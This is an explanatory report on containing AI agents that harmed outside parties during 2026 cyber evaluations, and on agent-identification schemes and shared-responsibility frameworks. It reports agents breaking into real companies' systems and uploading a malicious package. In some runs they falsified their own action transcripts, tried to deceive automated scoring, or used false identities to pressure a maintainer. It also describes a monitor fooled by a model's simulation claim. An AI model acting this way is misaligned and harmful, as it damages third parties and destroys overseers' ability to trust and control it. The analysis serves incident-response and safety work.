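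The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI made its role public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent.

The shutdown of the models took longer:

- By July 23, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models, and the company locked down the model files.
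- On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, and of models derived from it.
- On July 29, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was still running at low traffic and which nobody had found earlier.

OpenAI owned the models and the servers and employed everyone involved, but still took ten days from the alert to stop the last known copy. Withdrawing a model quickly requires a complete list of where it is running. OpenAI says it is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations by the type of work, agent or task.

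OpenAI also set back its own research by pausing some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to OpenAI, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on August 26. Customers lost no service, which made a broad halt easier to choose than it would be for a model that thousands of businesses use.

### Other companies on the agents' route

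The agents reached Hugging Face through systems that belonged to others. From July 9 to 13, they stored files and stolen credentials in a user's account at a storage company that OpenAI's technical report calls Organization 1. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login, and launched much of the attack from it. Modal told OpenAI that the agents had not compromised its platform.

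In a July 28 update to its first announcement, OpenAI said agents had accessed four accounts at four services during the Hugging Face incident. These were the relay, the storage account and two accounts whose contents the agents only read. Agents had used a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the companies that run these services, but did not say when it had told each one. Its technical report describes an examination of the storage account after the July 19 alert, so OpenAI's own warning to the company that runs it probably came at least six days after the agents had finished with the account.

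Any of these companies could have cut part of the route. The storage company could have suspended the account, and Modal or its customer could have closed the application. But the agents logged in to the storage account with a valid credential that the account's owner had leaked, so their visits may have looked like ordinary use. The agents also relied on public tools such as text-sharing and screenshot sites, and could have switched between them. Someone could have stopped the whole attack only at its two ends, OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face.

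JFrog supplied the flawed package server. It could fix the software for all its customers, and OpenAI worked with it to test the fixes. JFrog could not stop the agents, because OpenAI ran its own copy of the product.

### The independent review

Wijk and colleagues work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

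OpenAI said in July that its agents had been trying to get the test's solutions. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Many had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

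In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The examples were small trials, and the reviewers may have missed others. An investigator who relies only on the platform's record could overlook something that agents left behind. Hugging Face's engineers compared the agents' records with the company's separate logs, which provided a useful check.

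The review does not cover how well OpenAI responded. It ends on July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act, and leaves out the company's safeguards, investigation and plans for improvement. OpenAI's report is therefore the only source for the times of its own halts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases that the text points out. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

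### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI is writing an incident response protocol for cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, according to Section IX.D of its technical report. The protocol will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to leave a sandbox or unauthorised coordination between agents, and the response required at each level of severity. It will also name the teams that must take part and specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

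These are the decisions that went wrong in June and July. On June 27, on-call staff let a run continue, and on July 7, evaluations resumed even though the people in charge did not know about the message board. A restart rule would help only if the people who approve restarts see the earlier alerts, which is presumably why OpenAI plans to involve several teams.

When OpenAI's monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts, staff now have 30 minutes from being paged to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. If this rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on July 19, and someone had been paged at once, the pause would have come at about 12:33 instead of 17:37. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody answers.

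OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors by studying this same incident, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

The published plan is much less specific about parties outside OpenAI. Staff are to coordinate notices to them "where appropriate", with no deadline, and the plan describes no way for an affected service to request a pause. Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have stopped its agents earlier, but Hugging Face would still have had no way to make it do so.

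### Attacks that Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on Thursday, July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after it found runs that might have gone online. By Friday it had identified six runs in which agents had broken into the systems of three organisations. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday, July 27, but had still not reached one of them when it published its findings on July 30.

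Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking, but the earliest of these attacks dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

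The attacks ended in different ways:

- **A company with the wrong name.** In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model's written reasoning recognised that the company was real, and the attack went on. Nobody stopped it.
- **A package on PyPI.** Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had downloaded and run it, including a scanner at a security company, and the agent used credentials from that scanner to enter more of the company's systems.
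- **An unrelated application.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It ended the attack when it concluded that the target was real.

PyPI could remove the package without knowing anything about Anthropic or its test, because it could judge the file itself. The removal stopped new downloads, but the agent still had the credentials it had already collected.

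The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because when Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript in a later assessment, it continued the attack most of the time. According to the same assessment, Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the company's records as well as copying data.

Anthropic's first search had missed some runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

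Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. After more experiments it concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on. This affects how a provider should monitor its agents. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, one type that reads a model's reasoning after a run missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. The monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught these behaviours.

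Anthropic supplied the models and the instructions, and Irregular built the test environment. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests began or read the records afterwards. Anthropic says it is planning its improvements as if it alone were responsible, and it has set security requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Those requirements are useful because dividing the work between two competent companies allowed the mistake to go unnoticed.

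### AISI's test and the people who said no

Of the three cases, only AISI's used models from companies that were not running the test. AISI was the deployer and ran the agents on its own research systems. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the most active models, with their filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off for AISI. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

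The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public GitHub project, then created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

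The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Neither had any connection with AISI or authority over the agent, and neither could end its run. But the maintainer's refusal kept the code from reaching the project's users. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

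On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed change on GitHub. The team ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI also closed its staff's access to the most capable models.

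The one hour from alert to halt was by far the shortest of the three incidents, but the agents had been misbehaving since July 25. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test, but its general security monitoring flagged the use of Tor. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

Accounts, messages and code remained on GitHub after the runs ended. One agent had posted an offer to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so containment also required removing this material. AISI told GitHub what had happened and worked with it to remove the material and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, searched nearly four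 million messages from earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

Anthropic, the model provider, responded mostly after the event. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely, and that it would work with AISI to learn more. AISI's report mentions no intervention by Anthropic or OpenAI during the test. Because the filters were off, neither company had its usual automatic means of refusing the agent's requests.

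On October 23, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the software project. In the later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic said it also planned to analyse the transcripts from AISI's test.

That assessment already contains experiments on the same model's behaviour in the PyPI attack. Anthropic found that hints that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and that the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate is too high for testers to rely on a model to stop itself, which supports Perez's case for controls that the agent cannot alter.

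### Tests with the usual safeguards removed

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests. Meta has disclosed a similar case, in which a model accidentally gained internet access during a test and exploited a flaw at another company. Martin's explanation fits Anthropic and largely fits AISI, but it fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI's network monitoring raised an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated decided to let the run continue.

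All three organisations were running tests with reduced safeguards, so their experience may not apply to agents in ordinary use. OpenAI found afterwards that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack other systems when it ran them with the instructions and software of its public products. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three attacks it disclosed in July. These are the companies' own results, but normal safeguards would probably have stopped at least some of this activity.

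However, those safeguards look for signs of a cyberattack and would probably miss the jar orders or the deletion at PocketOS. So the July incidents are better evidence about break-ins than about the accidents a typical business is likely to have.

The number of companies involved also affects how quickly an incident can be contained. In OpenAI's case, one company was the provider, platform and deployer, so its responders did not have to work out which customer was behind the agents, ask another firm to end a session, or worry about breaking a contract. If three separate companies had filled those roles, these steps would have taken time, and the five and a half hours between alert and halt could easily have become days. However, a provider with paying customers has account records and user identifiers, which might help it find a particular agent faster than OpenAI found the last copy of its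 research model.

These incidents are also unusually well documented. According to Fortune, by July 29 Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven points to its first announcement. OpenAI's full report followed four weeks later. Anthropic could go back to January because it had kept transcripts of its tests. A business that uses an agent for its orders may keep far fewer records, in which case a supplier that notices something odd would have only its own logs.

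## How can an affected service find out whose agent it is and reach someone who can stop it?

When the wholesaler notices the flood of jar orders on Saturday night, its logs contain the shop's account, the shop's key and the network addresses that sent the orders. It can trace the account to the shop, which is closed until Monday, and the addresses to the agent service or the cloud company whose servers the service rents. The prompt and the model's name are in other companies' records. The wholesaler can refuse the key on its own, but to have the run stopped, it has to reach the agent service and describe the orders precisely enough for someone there to find that run among thousands.

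Hugging Face had much worse clues in July. Some of the activity came from its own users' accounts, because OpenAI's agents had found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset. Other requests came through the application the agents had taken over at the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face did not know whether the model behind the requests was commercial or open-weight.

### The match of July 20

Hugging Face had an unusual source of evidence, the agents' own logs. It recovered some of them from the application at Modal while cutting the agents off, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. The logs showed the commands the agents had run and the answers they had submitted to a test. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyberGym. This evidence pointed to a test on those benchmarks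 but did not show who was running it.

OpenAI's investigation began with the July 19 alert about its own research systems, which gave no sign that Hugging Face was involved. Responders then traced the theft of a signing key to files in one account at the storage company known as Organization 1. They preserved the files before removing them, found Hugging Face credentials there on July 20, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

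The credentials showed that the agents had obtained keys to Hugging Face's systems, but not that they had broken in, because leaked keys circulate and anyone may pick one up. Hugging Face's reply that it had already replaced two of the keys was better evidence. It was replacing some secrets only as a precaution, but it knew an attacker had taken these two. Even so, OpenAI's technical report concludes from this only that both companies may have been investigating the same incident.

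Hugging Face then supplied two more clues from its own investigation. The first was the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server, which linked OpenAI's equipment to the attack. But an outside attacker could have broken into OpenAI, just as the agents had taken over the application at Modal. The second clue was the same account at Organization 1. A stranger could also have used that account, because its credentials had appeared in a public archive of leaked text. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if a stranger had used it, held the same two Hugging Face credentials and left traces of OpenAI's package server.

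Hugging Face could not have confirmed the link alone, because it had no access to OpenAI's runs. OpenAI had a better chance because the agents' activity was in its own records, but it did not yet know to search them for Hugging Face. It also did not know what the attacker had taken, because the public disclosure listed neither the stolen credentials nor the storage account. The companies had been in touch since July 17, when OpenAI enquired as a customer. If Hugging Face had mentioned the hostname then, OpenAI might have stopped its evaluation before agents broke into OpenAI's own research servers on July 19. OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found the hostname, so Hugging Face may not have found it in time.

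### Signatures, identifiers, tokens and records

Several schemes would give an affected service better clues from the start. They differ most in what happens when an agent uses someone else's credential.

| Means | Who issues it | What it reveals | Use by late 2026 | If the agent uses someone else's credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The platform, with its own key | Which company's service sent the request | Some hosted agents | Still leads to the platform, unless the agent goes through another system |
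| Agent identifier | A registry, identity company or platform | The person or company answerable for the agent | Proposals and early standards | The agent can leave it out or copy another one |
| Delegated token | The affected service or an identity provider | The user and the software acting for them | Common, but often without identifying the particular agent | Leads to the token's rightful owner |
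| Provenance record | The platform and the other parties in the chain | Which steps led to the action, and whose they were | Research | Shows the misuse, if the record is intact |

The best-established scheme for signed requests is Web Bot Auth. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says that the company running an agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed place on its web domain. The company's software signs each request with the private key, and the receiving site uses the public key to check the signature. The wholesaler would learn the agent service's domain, and therefore whom to contact, but not which customer or run had sent the orders.

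According to Lee in *The age of agents*, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, recognises signed agents separately from the search-engine crawlers and other bots it has vetted. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, compares its signature to a passport and acknowledges that the signature's usefulness depends on how many partners check it. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare decides whom to recognise. A company has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare drops it from the list if the traffic stops. This is a serious problem for a small company that wants access to websites, but it matters less for containment, because an affected service can itself check an unlisted company's signature.

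Reyzelman (2026) makes a related criticism in *Intent, Not Identity*, that knowing who an agent is is not enough for a site to decide whether to let it in. The wholesaler has already let the agent in, though, and now needs to know whom to contact.

A signature does not depend on the account the agent logs in to, so if an agent on a signing platform used a stolen password, the victim could still find the platform. But signatures would probably not have identified OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, because the agents sent their requests through other companies' systems. Signatures also do not cover every ordinary agent. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. He therefore also recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap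 or a fresh confirmation from the customer, which work whoever makes the request.

Thousands of people may be using a hosted agent, even one that a site recognises. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes the Hashed User ID, a code its network generates to help a site's staff investigate and block abusive accounts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can use the code to block one account behind a shared agent without shutting out the agent's other users. This would suit a wholesaler with a single misbehaving customer, but it would work badly against an agent with 14 leaked tokens, because each block would shut out an innocent account owner and the agent could move on to the next account.

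### Naming the party behind the agent

An agent's identifier would be more useful if it led to someone answerable for the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls such a link "thin identity" and illustrates the need for it with a hypothetical break-in in which an agent identifies itself in the logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent". The name suggests that Anthropic made the model, but the agent may have been working for another company. If the victim complained to Anthropic, Anthropic might be able to refuse further model calls, but the victim still wouldn't know who had sent the agent.

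Standards for such identifiers are at an early stage. Vouched, the identity company that runs the *Agentic Identity Webinar Series*, wrote one called KYA-OS and donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation. In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a coalition to take similar work to standards bodies, but according to Rijo, its members are unnamed. Cloudflare sells tools for managing agent traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

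A more basic weakness of voluntary identifiers is that the people behind agents will generally prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace, as *How to Count AIs* points out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that someone can run an open-weight model without a user account, so there may be no record of who ran it. Identifiers will probably help most with accidents like the jar flood, where the deployer has no reason to hide.

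An identifier can also be too general. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. An agent may start a second agent for part of a task, and the affected service then has to decide what it needs to know about each. If the wholesaler could quote an identifier for the running copy, the agent service could end that run at once. With only the software's name, the agent service would have to search through all its customers' runs.

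Delegated tokens raise the same problem. They let software act in a person's account without the person's password, and they can record both the user and the software, so the wholesaler would see that the agent service was acting for the shop. GitHub and many other services already issue these tokens, most of them based on a standard called OAuth. But according to Flanagan, OAuth's way of identifying software has not always distinguished a program from a running copy of it.

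A token shows whom its owner authorised, not necessarily who is using it now. The token that the PocketOS agent used led to the right company only because it belonged to the agent's deployer. The 14 tokens at Hugging Face led to uninvolved users. On July 12, according to OpenAI, an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. Anyone who can sign tokens can write any name into them, so adding a field naming the agent would not have helped.

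Provenance records would show both whose account the agent used and how it came to act. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes that agent systems produce these records continuously, linking each component to the party that develops, deploys or maintains it. A party's contribution would be the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's decisions were removed. The paper reports preliminary experiments, and the scheme is not in use. The calculation might help divide blame later, but on Saturday night a simple record linking an order number to an agent run would help the wholesaler more.

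Such a record is useful only if the agent cannot alter it. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their transcripts, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. A separate log that the agent cannot alter would show that it had obtained a stranger's token, even if the victim's records pointed to the stranger.

### Tracing an agent on request

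Chocron and colleagues propose that a victim send the model's vendor the details of an interaction it has observed, so that the vendor can match them to a session and an account. The vendor can then warn the operator, restrict or end the deployment, and preserve the evidence. This method does not require agents to disclose their operators all the time.

Such a match is plausible because each order confirmation goes into the next prompt, so the AI company also has the order number for as long as it keeps its records. A search for that number would find the right run even if the agent had used a stolen key. But the victim first has to know which company to ask, and in July Hugging Face would have had to try several. The method also depends on the company answering quickly, including at night and at weekends.

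Tracing on request protects privacy better than a permanent identifier does. Flanagan worries that websites could use information about agents to connect a person's activities in different places. One of her examples is an instruction to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. A service can check that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave that permission, and a provider can stop a run without naming its customer to the victim. The provider should tell the victim that it has found and stopped the run, and keep the records. It should disclose the customer's name if the customer agrees or the law requires it, since the victim may need the name later to claim compensation.

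### Finding a contact that works

If a request is unsigned, the victim can start with the network address it came from. Public registries list an abuse contact for most blocks of addresses, usually at the company that runs the network. For the jar orders, that company would be the agent service or its cloud host. In the July attack, the addresses might have led the victim to Modal instead of OpenAI, and Modal could not have ended OpenAI's evaluation.

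Many companies also publish an address for security reports, as Hugging Face did in its disclosure. Model providers have forms and addresses for reporting misuse, but a form helps only if it accepts the information the victim has. A form that asks for a username or a link to a conversation would suit someone who received a harmful answer from a chatbot, but not the wholesaler, which has order numbers, times and network addresses.

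National response teams, which coordinate responses to computer attacks within a country and with their counterparts abroad, can help when a victim cannot find the right company or gets no reply. They can pass on evidence and vouch for the sender, but they usually cannot stop an agent running on a private company's servers. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, but according to OpenAI, the two companies identified the source through direct contact with each other.

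Direct contact is fastest when the companies already know each other, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. A company whose agents have done harm must also be able to reach the victims, and Anthropic had not reached all of them by the time it published its findings.

### False reports

A company that stops agents on request gives outsiders a way to disrupt its customers. For example, a rival of the kitchenware shop could falsely report a flood of orders, or pose as a victim to find out which agent service the shop uses. An honest victim can also accuse the wrong party, as Hugging Face would have done if it had blamed the owners of the 14 tokens.

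GitHub largely avoids this problem with its revocation interface, because anyone who submits a token has shown that it is exposed. Most victims of an agent have no such proof, but the platform can compare the reported times and order numbers with its own logs. If they match, the platform could pause that one run while it investigates. A mistaken pause would delay only a few orders, but the platform should require stronger evidence before closing a whole account. If nothing matches, it can tell the sender that it found no matching activity without revealing who its customers are.

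### What a first notice should contain

The recipient should be able to find the run without writing back for more details. The wholesaler's first notice to the agent service might read:

> Since 22:40 UTC on Saturday, March 14, your servers have sent us about 6,000 orders, each for 50 glass jars. The orders use customer account 20817 and the order key ending in 4F9C. We attach the order numbers, times and network addresses. We stopped accepting the key at 01:15 UTC on Sunday, but requests are still arriving. We think an agent is repeating the same order, though we have not confirmed this. Please end the run, check for scheduled jobs and other agents that use this key, and keep all records. Someone will answer the phone number below all night.

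The agent service can search for the exact times and order numbers. The account number and the last characters of the key identify the customer without putting a working credential in an email. If two companies need to compare stolen secrets, they can exchange fingerprints (codes calculated from the secrets) and see which match. The notice also includes a question about scheduled jobs and other agents, which would continue after the run ended. Asking the recipient to keep its records reduces the risk that a hurried clean-up destroys the evidence. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials only because its responders had preserved the files at Organization 1.

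A first notice should also separate what the sender has seen from what it suspects. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but said it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice. The disclosure was suitable for the public, but it gave other companies no account names, hostnames or credential fingerprints to search for in their own logs. Hugging Face could have sent those details privately to the companies whose systems appeared in its investigation, even before it knew whether they were victims or the source of the attack.

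## How do published shared-responsibility models divide the work?

The wholesaler's notice will end the run only if someone at the agent service is responsible for reading it and has the authority to act on it. Several organisations have published shared-responsibility models, which assign such jobs by dividing security duties among a supplier, its customers and others in the chain.

Shared-responsibility models come from cloud computing, where the supplier secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it. Backslash Security gives the example of Deep Root Analytics, which exposed 198 million American voter records in 2017 through a badly configured storage area on Amazon's cloud. Amazon offered encryption and access controls, but Deep Root had not turned them on. How much the customer must secure depends on what it rents. A company that rents only computers must secure all the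 software it puts on them, while a subscriber to a finished application mostly looks after its own data, settings and users.

This rule assumes one supplier and one customer. An agent usually has several suppliers, and the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, warns that each can plausibly blame another when something fails. The harm may also occur in a system that neither the customer nor its suppliers control. Deep Root could close the leak because it controlled its own storage settings, but the kitchenware shop's agent does its damage in the wholesaler's system.

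### One accountable party for each component

The coalition's board approved its answer on May 26, 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and describes eight roles, which fit the jar case roughly as follows:

| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the jar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Business and Usage** | Policy, regulation and everyday use | AI system governance, AI system users | The shop and its employee |
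| **AI Information** | The data that the system may use | Data provider | The shop, for its stock records |
| **AI Application** | The software built around the model | Application developer, agentic platform and framework provider | The agent service |
| **AI Platform** | Hosting and running models and agents | AI platform provider, AI model serving, and again the agentic platform provider | The agent service, its cloud host and the AI company |
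| **AI Model Provider** | Developing and training the model | Model provider | The AI company |

The wholesaler does not appear in the last column because none of the eight roles describes it.

Under the framework, each component should have "exactly one accountable party", even if several companies work on it. The framework applies this rule to the different kinds of text in a prompt. If a customer subscribes to a finished application, the customer is accountable for what its users type, and the application's developer is accountable for the prompts that call tools and coordinate the steps. The shop would therefore be accountable for the instruction to reorder jars, and the agent service would probably be accountable for the faulty retries. If the shop had built the agent itself on rented servers, it would be accountable for both. This is a clear and useful way to decide who has to fix the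 agent.

The framework does not apply its rule consistently. For a customer that runs everything on rented servers, one matrix marks the application layer as "customer-owned", meaning the customer is fully accountable, but also as "provider-managed". A company that copied this matrix into a contract could end up in a dispute over who is responsible for that layer, which the framework is meant to prevent.

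### An immediate halt within ten seconds

Under the framework, people must be able to intervene immediately in the work of any autonomous agent. The application developer has to build the override, and the organisation using the agent has to decide when to use it and train its staff. Coalition for Secure AI offers this example of how an organisation might arrange its responses:

| Tier | Trigger | Response time | Who has authority |
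|---|---|---|---|
| **T1: Soft guidance** | Minor breach of a threshold | No fixed time | Automated system |
| **T2: Active redirect** | Agent approaches a boundary | About 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| **T3: Pause and review** | Breach of policy | About 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| **T4: Immediate halt** | Safety violation | About 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| **T5: Emergency shutdown** | Existential risk | Immediate | Chief information security officer or another executive |

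The fastest halt any tester managed in July took about an hour, far longer than the ten-second target. A person could meet that target only if they were already watching the agent, so most companies would need an automatic halt that the incident commander had approved in advance. Even a ten-second halt might have been too late for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

The table also leaves out detection. The jar flood might count as a policy breach, which calls for a pause within a minute, but nobody at the shop had noticed it. The triggers describe the agent's behaviour, and the table has no instructions for when the first sign of a problem is a call from another company.

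Dividing the override between developer and organisation makes sense, because an organisation cannot build a stop control into someone else's software, and the developer cannot know which of the organisation's tasks are safe to interrupt. But the organisation then depends on the developer, because it cannot carry out even an excellent override policy if the product has no stop control. The framework's testing requirements would expose this problem. Under them, organisations should test the override every three months for moderately autonomous agents, and monthly or after each deployment for the most autonomous ones.

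### Who answers as agents become more autonomous

The framework also changes who is accountable according to how independently an agent works. It uses six levels, adapted from a scale for self-driving vehicles:

- **L0 and L1:** The agent only provides information, or a person starts each action. The user or the user's organisation answers for what the agent does.
- **L2 and L3:** The agent works after a person approves its plan, or within limits while a person watches. Accountability for its behaviour moves to the application developer.
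- **L4 and L5:** People handle only exceptions, or review the work afterwards. The application developer and the agentic platform provider share accountability.

At the top two levels, the organisation is still accountable for the agent's boundaries, the rules for escalating problems and the means of intervening. For L5 agents, the Coalition for Secure AI advises the organisation to obtain contract terms that make the platform provider accountable for the results of the agent's decisions.

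The jar agent would probably be at L4, since it places orders on its own within one area of work. The agent service both developed the application and runs the platform, so it has no one to share accountability with. If two companies had filled those roles, they would have been jointly accountable for the agent's behaviour, as an exception to the rule of one accountable party. This exception applies to the agents that people supervise least, for which it matters most to be clear about who is accountable.

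### The incident-response appendix

Appendix A.3.2, "Incident Response", consists of an example prompt for an AI model that has been given the framework. The prompt is a question about who owns detection, containment, eradication and lessons learned when an attack on a customer-service chatbot exposes personal data. The framework does not include an answer, so the appendix assigns no duties.

Its main text does discuss a very similar attack. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, the platform provider for isolating customers from one another, and the application developer for the missing safeguards. The deploying organisation is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot may access and for having incident procedures. Each company can see from this division which defences to repair, but not who should switch off the chatbot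 while it is leaking data.

The Coalition for Secure AI leaves that decision to each organisation's plans. Its implementation playbook starts with 30 days of assessment, then 90 days of updating supplier contracts, writing incident procedures and testing coordination with suppliers. A bank may have the staff for this work, but a kitchenware shop probably doesn't, so in practice its agent service would have to supply the plan.

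### The Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* on June 22, 2026. It builds on an earlier list that divides 247 security objectives for AI systems among a cloud provider, a model provider, an orchestrated service provider, an application provider and an AI customer. Agent 3SRM maps these objectives to a ten-layer description of an agent system and identifies where the existing division of duties falls short for agents.

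Agent 3SRM also introduces the Agent Owner, the entity with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". If the shop were the owner, it could not tell the wholesaler that the faulty retries were the agent service's problem. Agent 3SRM also defines chains of accountability for agents that delegate work to sub-agents, so the shop could not deny accountability for a second agent that the first had started.

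A single accountable owner is simpler for the wholesaler to deal with than a different one for each component. But being accountable does not give the owner the means to stop the agent. If the shop had been named as owner, there would still have been nobody in the building on Saturday night.

An owner also has to know which agents it owns. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey published by Strata (2026), only 28% of respondents could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in every environment, and 21% kept a real-time inventory of their active agents. Strata sells identity software and has an interest in showing a problem, but even if the true figures were much better, many companies could not tell a caller whether an agent was theirs.

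### Advice for deployers

Three other publications give less detail about who does what, and much of their advice is for the organisation that deploys the agent.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as a model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, a set of tools, and an environment in which it runs. Anthropic trains its models to recognise malicious instructions, monitors traffic to block attacks, and pays attention to how its products ask for approval. It encourages customers to choose an agent's tools, data, permissions and environment carefully, and rightly says that security depends on the choices of every party involved. Backslash Security interprets this as the same division between supplier and customer as in cloud computing. That reading goes further than Anthropic's text, which describes good practice on both sides but does not assign either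 side duties in an incident, and so does not help a company decide whom to call.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more definite about accountability. It holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, accountable for the agents' actions. It advises organisations to settle obligations with suppliers by contract, ask for logs of tool calls, and reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. It also says each agent should have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Organisations should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and should block actions by default when the people who approve them cannot be reached. Blocking by default might have limited the jar flood if large or repeated orders had needed approval.

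IMDA includes examples from companies. The consulting firm PwC divides responsibility for a report-writing agent only within the company, among the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, the developers and the staff who review the drafts. The drug company MSD by default confines agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own system. This limit also protects others because it reduces the number of outside systems an agent can damage.

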